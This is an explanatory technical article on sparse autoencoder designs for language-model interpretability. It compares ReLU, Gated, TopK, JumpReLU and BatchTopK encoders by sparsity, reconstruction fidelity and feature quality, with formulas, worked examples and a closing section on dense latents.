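# Sparse autoencoder architectures: gains in sparsity and reconstruction, and their cost in feature quality

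## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector, and the SAE approximates that vector as a combination of a few units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept, so that a person can see what the model represents at that point in the text. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs by the computations inside it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed a series of new SAE designs and ranked them mostly by how accurately they rebuild activations from a given number of active units. It is harder to establish whether the higher-ranked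 designs also have better units, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model represents.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret individually because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, described in Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (concepts of its own) than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions instead of giving each one its own neuron. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) learned to do this when their input features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs.

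A two-feature example shows why sparsity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes storing two on/off features in a single number by adding 1 when the first is present and subtracting 1 when the second is. A positive value then means the first feature is present and a negative value means the second is, so the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, both appear together on 0.01%, and reading off the sign recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout recovers at most half of that variance, however rare the features are.

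Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each have their own neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions still don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that methods like the SAE can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The case for SAEs therefore does not depend on the hypothesis that motivated them, because with or without superposition the useful directions are not the individual neurons and have to be found.

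### The original ReLU design

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract interpretable units from a one-layer transformer, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the same idea to the problem of polysemantic neurons. The design that later work treats as the baseline has one hidden layer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder and decoder as

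$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, usually many more than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent fires only when $x$ points far enough along that latent's encoder direction to clear a threshold set by the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$. Each latent also has a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the decoder directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and their number $M$ is its width. The benchmark SAEs used in later comparisons have between about 4,000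 and 65,000 latents, while OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of all latent activations, and it pushes latents towards zero. Halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues follow Bricken and colleagues in holding each decoder column at length one.

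Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute because it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. The newer Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK encoders avoid this mismatch in different ways.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, because each latent adds to the average the fraction of tokens on which it fires. For example, an SAE with three latents that fire on 50%, 20% and 10% of tokens has an L0 of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. This holds whether or not the latents fire on the same tokens. If they fire independently, 36% of tokens activate none of them and some activate two or three, but L0 is still 0.8.

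Researchers usually study SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200. At an L0 of 50 and a width of 65,000, the average latent fires on fewer than one token in a thousand, but firing rates can vary widely across latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

Fidelity, the closeness of the reconstruction to the original, has three common measures. The simplest is the squared error from the training loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, which makes the number easier to read. Explained variance turns this around and gives the share of the variation that the SAE captures. In the form that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, it is

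$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}$$

where $i$ runs over the entries of the activation vector and each variance is over tokens. An SAE with no systematic bias and a normalised error of 0.1 has an explained variance of 0.9.

Neither number measures whether the reconstruction keeps the part of the activation that the language model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues, who looked at the direction of greatest variance at one site in a model. After the first token position, changing the activation along that direction had no functional effect. An SAE trained on reconstruction still had 593 latents for it, while one trained end to end had two.

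Loss recovered is a more direct check. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the language model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the score is (2.2 − 12)/(2.0 − 12) = 0.98.

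That 0.98 overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because zeroing an activation in the main pathway of a model does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Gao and colleagues found that their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% by this formula, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, which changes the denominator, and Shi and colleagues note that the two kinds of score are not comparable.

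### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

Fidelity alone is not enough to rank two SAEs, because letting more latents fire nearly always improves it. Researchers therefore train SAEs of each design at several sparsity levels, by varying $\lambda$ or whatever else controls L0, and plot fidelity against L0. The curve through the best points is that design's sparsity–fidelity frontier. A design is better by this standard if its curve lies above the others, meaning that it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0, or equally accurately with fewer active latents.

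Such a plot means little unless the SAEs are comparable in other ways. A wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0, and some designs take more compute to train. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues takes up to 1.5 times as much, so they gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Some of their curves did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

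The frontier of L0 against fidelity became the standard comparison because nothing better was available. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explains that the true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. L0 and fidelity can be measured without knowing those features and without labelled data, and they are close to what the training loss optimises. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, observe that papers on new designs typically lead with the frontier, while their results on interpretability are secondary or inconclusive. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still evaluates its SAEs by L0 and fidelity, though it warns that explained variance does not account for how reconstruction errors affect the model's performance.

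Gao and colleagues, whose own design did well on the frontier, pointed out that an SAE could score perfectly on it and still be useless. An SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could hold a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, each with a decoder direction pointing exactly at that activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing. Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but the example shows that the frontier can't define quality. Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since the Matryoshka design in their own benchmark does worse on the frontier than some rivals and better on several other tests.

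### Four senses of feature quality

Chanin defines SAE quality as how well latent directions align with semantically meaningful features. That is a reasonable target, but it combines properties that don't always occur together, and the wider literature uses "feature quality" to mean any of four things.

- **Explainability.** A person or a language model can describe in words what makes the latent fire.
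- **Accurate firing.** The latent fires whenever its concept is present, and only then.
- **Match to the model.** The latent corresponds to a feature that the language model itself represents and uses.
- **Usefulness.** The latent helps with a task, such as detecting a concept in text (probing) or changing the model's behaviour (editing).

A latent can seem explainable even if its explanation is wrong about when it fires. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to the explanation "fires on the word stop", which covers every case where the latent fires but also many where it does not.

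A high explainability score is also weak evidence that training found directions that match the model's own. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly, and trained the rest. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The result does not make trained dictionaries worthless, because the remaining parameters still learned something, and SAEs with a frozen decoder did markedly worse on a test of control over a known circuit in GPT-2 small.

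A latent with the right direction may still fire at the wrong times. In a toy setting by Bal, which Shi and colleagues also review, SAEs closely matched the directions of 22 known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of these features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this happened for up to 17. An SAE's usefulness also depends on how it compares with other methods, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks in their benchmark.

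Researchers quantify parts of this with downstream scores, which measure how useful the latents are. Comparisons of SAE designs repeatedly use five of these scores, all in SAEBench.

- Automated interpretability: a language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which passages in a fresh set will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.
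- k-sparse probing: for a labelled concept such as sentiment, researchers pick the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and train a simple classifier on those alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept well.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example only male professors and female nurses, then set to zero the latents most associated with gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement in telling professions apart that this recovers.
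- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): researchers set to zero the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and compare the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the classifiers for other classes.
- RAVEL: researchers transfer latent values from one entity to another, aiming for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score rewards changing the intended attribute and leaving the others alone.

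Automated interpretability tests explainability, and the other four scores mostly test usefulness. They test accurate firing only indirectly. Chanin notes that k-sparse probing does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the classifier can learn its own cut-off. No score directly measures how well the latents match the model's own features, since that would require a list of those features, which is not available. Chanin also advises against using SCR and TPP at all because of concerns about their reliability, so any ranking that relies on them needs care.

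Most newer SAE designs were developed to raise fidelity at a given L0, and they have succeeded. Do explainability, accurate firing, match to the model and usefulness improve along with fidelity?

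## How Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK encoders improve the frontier

Whether better reconstruction affects feature quality depends on where the improvement comes from. An SAE may reconstruct better because the same latents have more accurate activation strengths, which should not make the features worse. It may also reconstruct better because training has produced different latents, which could be better or worse than the old ones. The four designs that replaced the ReLU encoder in 2024 (Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) improve reconstruction in both ways, and all of them came from attempts to remove the L1 penalty's side effects.

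### What the L1 penalty and the ReLU get wrong

Consider an SAE with a single latent, whose decoder direction has length one, and an input that contains the matching feature at size 1. If the latent reports the value $f$, the squared error is $(1-f)^2$ and the L1 penalty is $\lambda f$, so training minimises

$$(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope of this expression, $-2(1-f)+\lambda$, is zero at $f = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent's activation for a feature of size 1 is therefore 0.8. The loss is then 0.36 (0.04 from error and 0.32 from the penalty), compared with 0.4 for an accurate activation of 1. This underestimate, called shrinkage, does not improve sparsity, since one latent is active either way. For a feature of size $s$, the same calculation gives $s-\lambda/2$, so every feature loses 0.2 and weak features lose the largest share. A feature of size 0.3 is reduced to 0.1,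 and anything below 0.2 disappears.

If training instead added a flat penalty of 0.4 for each active latent, however strongly it activated, the best activation for a feature of size 1 would be exactly 1. That would give a loss of 0.4, while any other non-zero activation would add reconstruction error to the 0.4, and an activation of zero would give a loss of 1. The latent would be inactive only for features with $s^2 < \lambda$, which here means those smaller than about 0.63, and it would represent stronger features at full size.

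Shrinkage is large in real ReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the Gated SAE, measured it by finding the rescaling of an SAE's reconstructions that minimises the error. Their measure, $\gamma$, is 1 when no rescaling helps and below 1 when the reconstructions are too small. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google, $\gamma$ was 0.77 at an L0 of 10 and 0.87 at an L0 of 46. These SAEs read the residual stream, the main pathway that carries activations from layer to layer, after layer 20. Every Gated SAE at the same layer with an L0 between 8 and 123 had a $\gamma$ within 2% of 1.

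The ReLU has a separate defect, which would remain even if the L1 penalty caused no shrinkage. Its threshold determines both whether the latent fires and how much is subtracted from the reading when it does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is present on half of all inputs. When the feature is absent, the reading along the encoder direction is noise around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because other features overlap with this one. When it is present, the reading is around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU with its threshold at 0 correctly outputs 2 for a reading of 2, but it fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. With the threshold at 1, it fires on only about 16% of them, but it outputs 1 for a reading of 2. Doubling the output corrects the value for a reading of 2 but distorts others, since 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3.

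A function that returns zero below the threshold and the full reading above it avoids the dilemma:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$ it fires on the same 16% of empty inputs, and it leaves values of 2 and 1.5 unchanged. Each of the four newer encoders contains some version of this jump. They differ in what sets the threshold and in how training handles the jump.

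### Gated: one path detects, another measures

The Gated encoder computes two quantities for each latent. A gate decides whether the latent fires, and a magnitude path decides how strongly:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

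The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two full encoder matrices would raise the parameter count by half, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive scale, which leaves only two extra parameters per latent. With this sharing, the Gated encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder whose threshold depends on the two biases and the scale. It differs from the later JumpReLU SAE in how it is trained.

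Training is awkward because the gate is a step. Moving a gate reading from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing in the output, so the reconstruction error sends no gradient back to the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with a loss of three terms:

$$\big\|x - \hat x(\tilde f(x))\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \big\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\big\|_1 + \big\|x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\big)\big\|_2^2$$

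The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate readings and by itself would close every gate. The last loss term prevents this by penalizing the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from those readings. The readings still shrink, as in a ReLU SAE, but the actual reconstruction doesn't use their magnitudes. Freezing the copy keeps the shrunken readings from altering the dictionary.

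Gated SAEs take more compute to train because the extra term needs a second pass through the decoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on a one-layer model. Letting the extra term update the decoder lowered fidelity, and giving the two paths fully separate matrices made it slightly worse despite the added flexibility. Freezing the decoder may matter less than that test implied. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE, reports a similar frontier for a Gated variant with an unfrozen decoder and an L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. This variant also needed no resampling, the practice of periodically re-initialising latents that have stopped firing.

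### TopK: keep the k largest

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder, which they took from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, computes a reading for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ plays the role of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the ReLU design, and the main loss is just the squared error, with no L1 term to cause shrinkage. Researchers can also set L0 directly, whereas with a penalty they have to train several SAEs to see what L0 each value of $\lambda$ yields. One can think of TopK as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes for each token so that exactly $k$ latents are active.

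The price is a problem with latents that never win. A latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient, so one that falls behind early can stay silent for good. Such dead latents also afflict other designs, and the problem grows with width. In Gao and colleagues' tests up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK. They flag a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. On each input they then take the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and train those to reconstruct whatever the live latents missed:

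$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat e\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat x$$

where $\hat e$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error $e$. This adds about 10% to the compute. Together with a starting point in which each encoder direction matches its decoder direction, it left only 7% of latents dead in the SAE with 16 million latents.

A TopK SAE is also tuned to the $k$ it was trained with. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved a little when a trained SAE used slightly more latents than in training, but got much worse when it used many more. They interpreted this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. Their fix, Multi-TopK, adds the reconstruction loss at $4k$ latents, weighted by one eighth, to the loss at $k$. The SAE then works at any sparsity up to $4k$, with slightly lower fidelity at $k$ itself. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train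 One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, averaged the loss over all budgets from 1 to 128 latents. Computing it at every eighth budget worked just as well.

### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

The JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and charges directly for the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat x(f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

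This is the flat charge from the one-feature example. The obstacle is that the threshold appears only inside steps. For any single token, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes whether the latent fires, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a small rise in the threshold silences the latent on the few tokens whose readings sat just above it. They derived the gradient of this average:

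$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat x)$$

Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the latent's pre-activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. $I_i$ is the increase in reconstruction error from removing a borderline firing, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and removing a borderline firing adds 0.3 to the error on average, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold. If it adds 0.5, training lowers the threshold. For a lone feature whose size equals the pre-activation, removing a borderline firing adds $\theta_i^2$ to the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ that is 0.63, the same cut-off as before.

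To estimate this gradient from a finite batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues count only the tokens whose reading falls inside a narrow window around the threshold. The forward pass uses the true step, and the backward pass substitutes a slope of $1/\varepsilon$ inside a window of width $\varepsilon$, a kind of substitution called a straight-through estimator. Narrowing the window reduces bias but leaves fewer tokens, which makes the estimates noisier. The researchers chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for activations rescaled to a mean squared length of one, and found that the shape of the substitute slope made little difference.

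In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty sends gradients only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder directions receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. In ReLU and Gated SAEs, the sparsity penalty also affects the encoder directions. JumpReLU and TopK therefore change how the latents are learned as well as how their activations are computed.

A JumpReLU SAE takes less compute to train than a Gated or TopK SAE because each step needs only one forward and backward pass, with no second decoder run and no search for the $k$ largest activations. Its drawback is that nobody can predict what L0 a given $\lambda$ will produce. One solution, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is to replace the penalty with $\lambda\,(\|f(x)\|_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$. The resulting SAEs ended close to their target L0 and on a similar frontier.

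### BatchTopK: a budget shared across tokens

TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, which Gao and colleagues themselves thought was probably suboptimal. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. The loss is the squared error plus the AuxK term.

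Suppose a batch has two tokens and an average of two active latents per token. Token A contains one feature, and its largest readings are 1.0 for that feature and 0.1 from noise. Token B contains three features, with readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. TopK with $k=2$ keeps the noise on token A and drops the 0.7 feature on token B. If the decoder directions are at right angles, dropping that feature adds $0.7^2 = 0.49$ to the squared error. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings across both tokens, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it keeps all four real features with the same total number of latents.

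However, the shared budget goes to the largest activations, and a token with many features doesn't always have large ones. If token A's only activation were 0.3 and token B had a fourth activation of 0.4, B would take all four slots and A would get none. Training batches held 4,096 tokens, so a token doesn't compete with one particular neighbour, but weak features still lose out to strong ones anywhere in the batch.

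A rule that depends on the rest of the batch is a nuisance after training, since the latents active on a token would depend on which other texts a researcher happened to process with it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving reading in each of many batches and average these into one threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for all latents. The number of active latents varied widely across tokens, from one to more than 80. The cluster at the low end came from the start-of-text token, which carries little information but on which a TopK SAE would still use $k$ latents.

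### How large the gains were

The four papers that introduced these designs tested them on different models and against different baselines, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

| Design | Model and layer | Width | Result on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Gemma-7B, layer 20 | 131,072 (ReLU: 196,608) | Recovers 97.1% of the loss at an L0 of 12.3; ReLU needs 27.8 |
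| TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 32,768 | Lower squared error than ReLU at equal L0, about level with Gated |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | about 131,000 | Better than Gated at equal L0, equal to TopK or slightly better |
| BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 12,288 | Better than TopK and JumpReLU at L0 of 16, 32 and 64 |
| BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | Better than TopK at the same three L0 values; mixed against JumpReLU |

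Only the Gated paper gives exact numbers for its gain, while the others plot theirs as curves. Loss recovered makes every SAE on the residual stream look good, so the rise in the language model's own prediction loss is more informative. At an L0 of about 28, replacing the activations with the Gated reconstruction raised that loss by 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the ReLU reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that at many sites a Gated SAE needs half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE for the same fidelity. They found the improvement at every site they tested in the open model Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual-stream and feed-forward sites in Gemma-7B.

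Part of that gain comes from how badly some ReLU SAEs trained. On the residual stream after layer 27 of Gemma-7B, fewer than 4% of the ReLU latents ever fired, compared with about 30% of the Gated latents. The ReLU SAEs recovered 39% to 62% of the loss, and the Gated ones 82% to 90%. With most of the dictionary dead, this gap is weak evidence of how well a ReLU encoder can perform. The layer-20 comparison is fairer, since 88% of the ReLU latents and 97% of the Gated latents were alive.

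Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own result. ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. A pruning step that takes little compute might remove them after training and close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then cutting off its weak activations at test time was sometimes better than training with a penalty high enough to reach the same L0 directly.

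In Gao and colleagues' experiments, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with width at a fixed L0 of 128 and was larger on the language model's prediction loss than on squared error. The later gains are small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement. BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU on GPT-2 small may be partly due to training time, because Bussmann and colleagues trained on one billion tokens and the JumpReLU study used eight billion. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error at every L0 Bussmann and colleagues tried, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at all but the lowest.

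By 2025, the choice among the newer encoders mattered less than the training loss. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B at several sparsity levels. A single SAE trained for every sparsity level up to 128 active latents matched or beat all of them. Using a fixed threshold instead of a fixed $k$ at inference also made little difference. It lowered the explained variance of a TopK SAE trained at 64 active latents from 0.858 to 0.851 and raised that of a BatchTopK SAE by 0.001.

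### What the ratings found

Both Rajamanoharan papers had people rate latents. For the Gated SAE, raters judged 342 randomly chosen latents, 150 from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which design each came from. They answered whether they could find an explanation that fitted the latent, particularly its strongest activations, with yes (2 points), maybe (1) or no (0). When ratings by the same person at the same site and layer were compared, Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they are more interpretable gave $p = 0.06$. That isn't enough to claim an improvement, but it is reasonable evidence that Gated latents are no less interpretable on this measure.

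The JumpReLU study compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, and the three designs received similar ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had the language model Gemini Flash describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predict their activations from the descriptions. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU latents than for Gated ones, and much lower for latents from an untrained SAE. The differences between latents of the same design were much larger than the differences between designs.

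Neither part of that study included a ReLU SAE, so the case that JumpReLU latents are as explainable as ReLU latents depends on combining two comparisons, ReLU with Gated and Gated with JumpReLU.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU directly, using an automatic method that needs fewer resources. The method builds a set of short word patterns from texts that activate a latent, then measures how many of the latent's firings the patterns predict (recall) and how many of the predicted firings are real (precision). At the same width and a similar L0, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times). The researchers take this as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak firings. The method can only capture simple token patterns, so it is a poor test of latents for abstract concepts. On 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment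 or language, the best single TopK latent also generally did better than the best single ReLU latent. These results favour TopK on quality as well as fidelity. Bussmann and colleagues did not test BatchTopK this way, but expected it to match TopK because the two designs are so similar.

These ratings are too few to detect small differences between designs. Each design in the JumpReLU study had 135 human ratings, and if about 70% of latents earned a "yes", chance alone could separate two equally good designs by about 11 percentage points. The automated scores cover many more latents, but Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also pooled SAEs of very different sparsity for each design. Balagansky and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with 128 active latents scored lower on automated interpretability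 than those trained with 32, so unless L0 is held fixed, a difference in scores between designs can come from L0 rather than the encoder.

A random sample of latents also poorly represents the ones a researcher sees when reading an SAE's output. In the JumpReLU study, up to 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, which is at most about 80 latents in a dictionary of 131,000. A random sample of 135 latents would include none of these more than 90% of the time, but a researcher looking at the active latents on an ordinary token would see them often.

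Ratings based on activating text also miss cases where the latent should have fired but didn't, because the rater sees only text where it fired. A latent for French text that stays silent on a tenth of French passages looks perfect in such a test. So does a latent that fires on one clear combination of two concepts, even if the language model represents them separately. In the terms of the previous section, the launch studies tested explainability but mostly did not test accurate firing or the match to the model.

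### Which gains could come at the expense of features

Removing shrinkage is harmless because it changes how strongly a latent fires, not which texts activate it. It also accounts for little of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained ReLU SAEs and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Gao and colleagues fixed the set of active latents on each input and optimised their strengths. The ReLU strengths rose on average, while the TopK strengths showed no such bias, and the correction again closed only part of the gap. Most of the advantage of these designs therefore comes from which latents fire or from the latents themselves.

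Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether Gated SAEs do better because of their dictionaries or their encoders. They kept only the decoder of each SAE and replaced its encoder with a search procedure that finds a good set of active latents for every input. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best ReLU dictionary was comparable to the best Gated one. Most of the difference seems to come from the Gated encoder, which got closer to what the search achieved with the same dictionary. For reconstruction with 10 active latents, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 worked better than one trained at an L0 of 10. Training at a low L0 may therefore make the dictionary itself worse, whatever the encoder.

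BatchTopK's shared budget need not harm features either. TopK forces latents to fire on tokens that have too few features to fill the quota. BatchTopK avoids this, which should make firing more accurate. All four designs also cut off weak activations, which can help or harm feature quality. The cut-off improves accuracy when the weak activations are noise from overlapping features, as in the noisy reading example. When a feature is present but weak, the latent now misses it, and this barely changes the frontier because weak activations contribute so little to the reconstruction.

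The remaining gains come from latents that differ from those of a ReLU SAE, and fidelity doesn't measure whether these latents correspond better to the model's features. Training with an L0 penalty or a fixed $k$ favors latents that reduce squared error on enough tokens, whether or not each one represents a single concept. There is a hint of this in the JumpReLU study, where JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents were harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could suppress them, but warned that this might push JumpReLU's curve back towards that of the Gated SAE. If so, these frequent latents account for part of JumpReLU's advantage.

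## Dense latents: units that fire on a large share of tokens

Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%, though some comparisons also count latents above 1%. Some latents fire on as many as half of all tokens. Dense latents conflict with the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that features are rare. They are also hard to interpret by looking at the texts that activate them, because these can make up a third of all text. Dense latents may arise because the sparsity objective penalizes them only lightly, so that training produces them whether or not they correspond to anything in the language model. Alternatively, they may represent signals in the language model that are present on most tokens.

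### Why counting active latents makes them cheap

Suppose a latent fires on 30% of tokens, with an average activation of 20 when it fires. It adds an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 per token to an L1 penalty and 0.3 to an L0 penalty. If its average activation were 2, it would add 0.6 to the L1 penalty and still 0.3 to the L0 penalty. The two penalties have different coefficients, so their values aren't directly comparable, but within one SAE, L1 penalizes the strong latent ten times as much as the weak one, while L0 penalizes them equally. TopK also treats them equally, without a penalty, because a latent takes up one of the $k$ places however strongly it fires.

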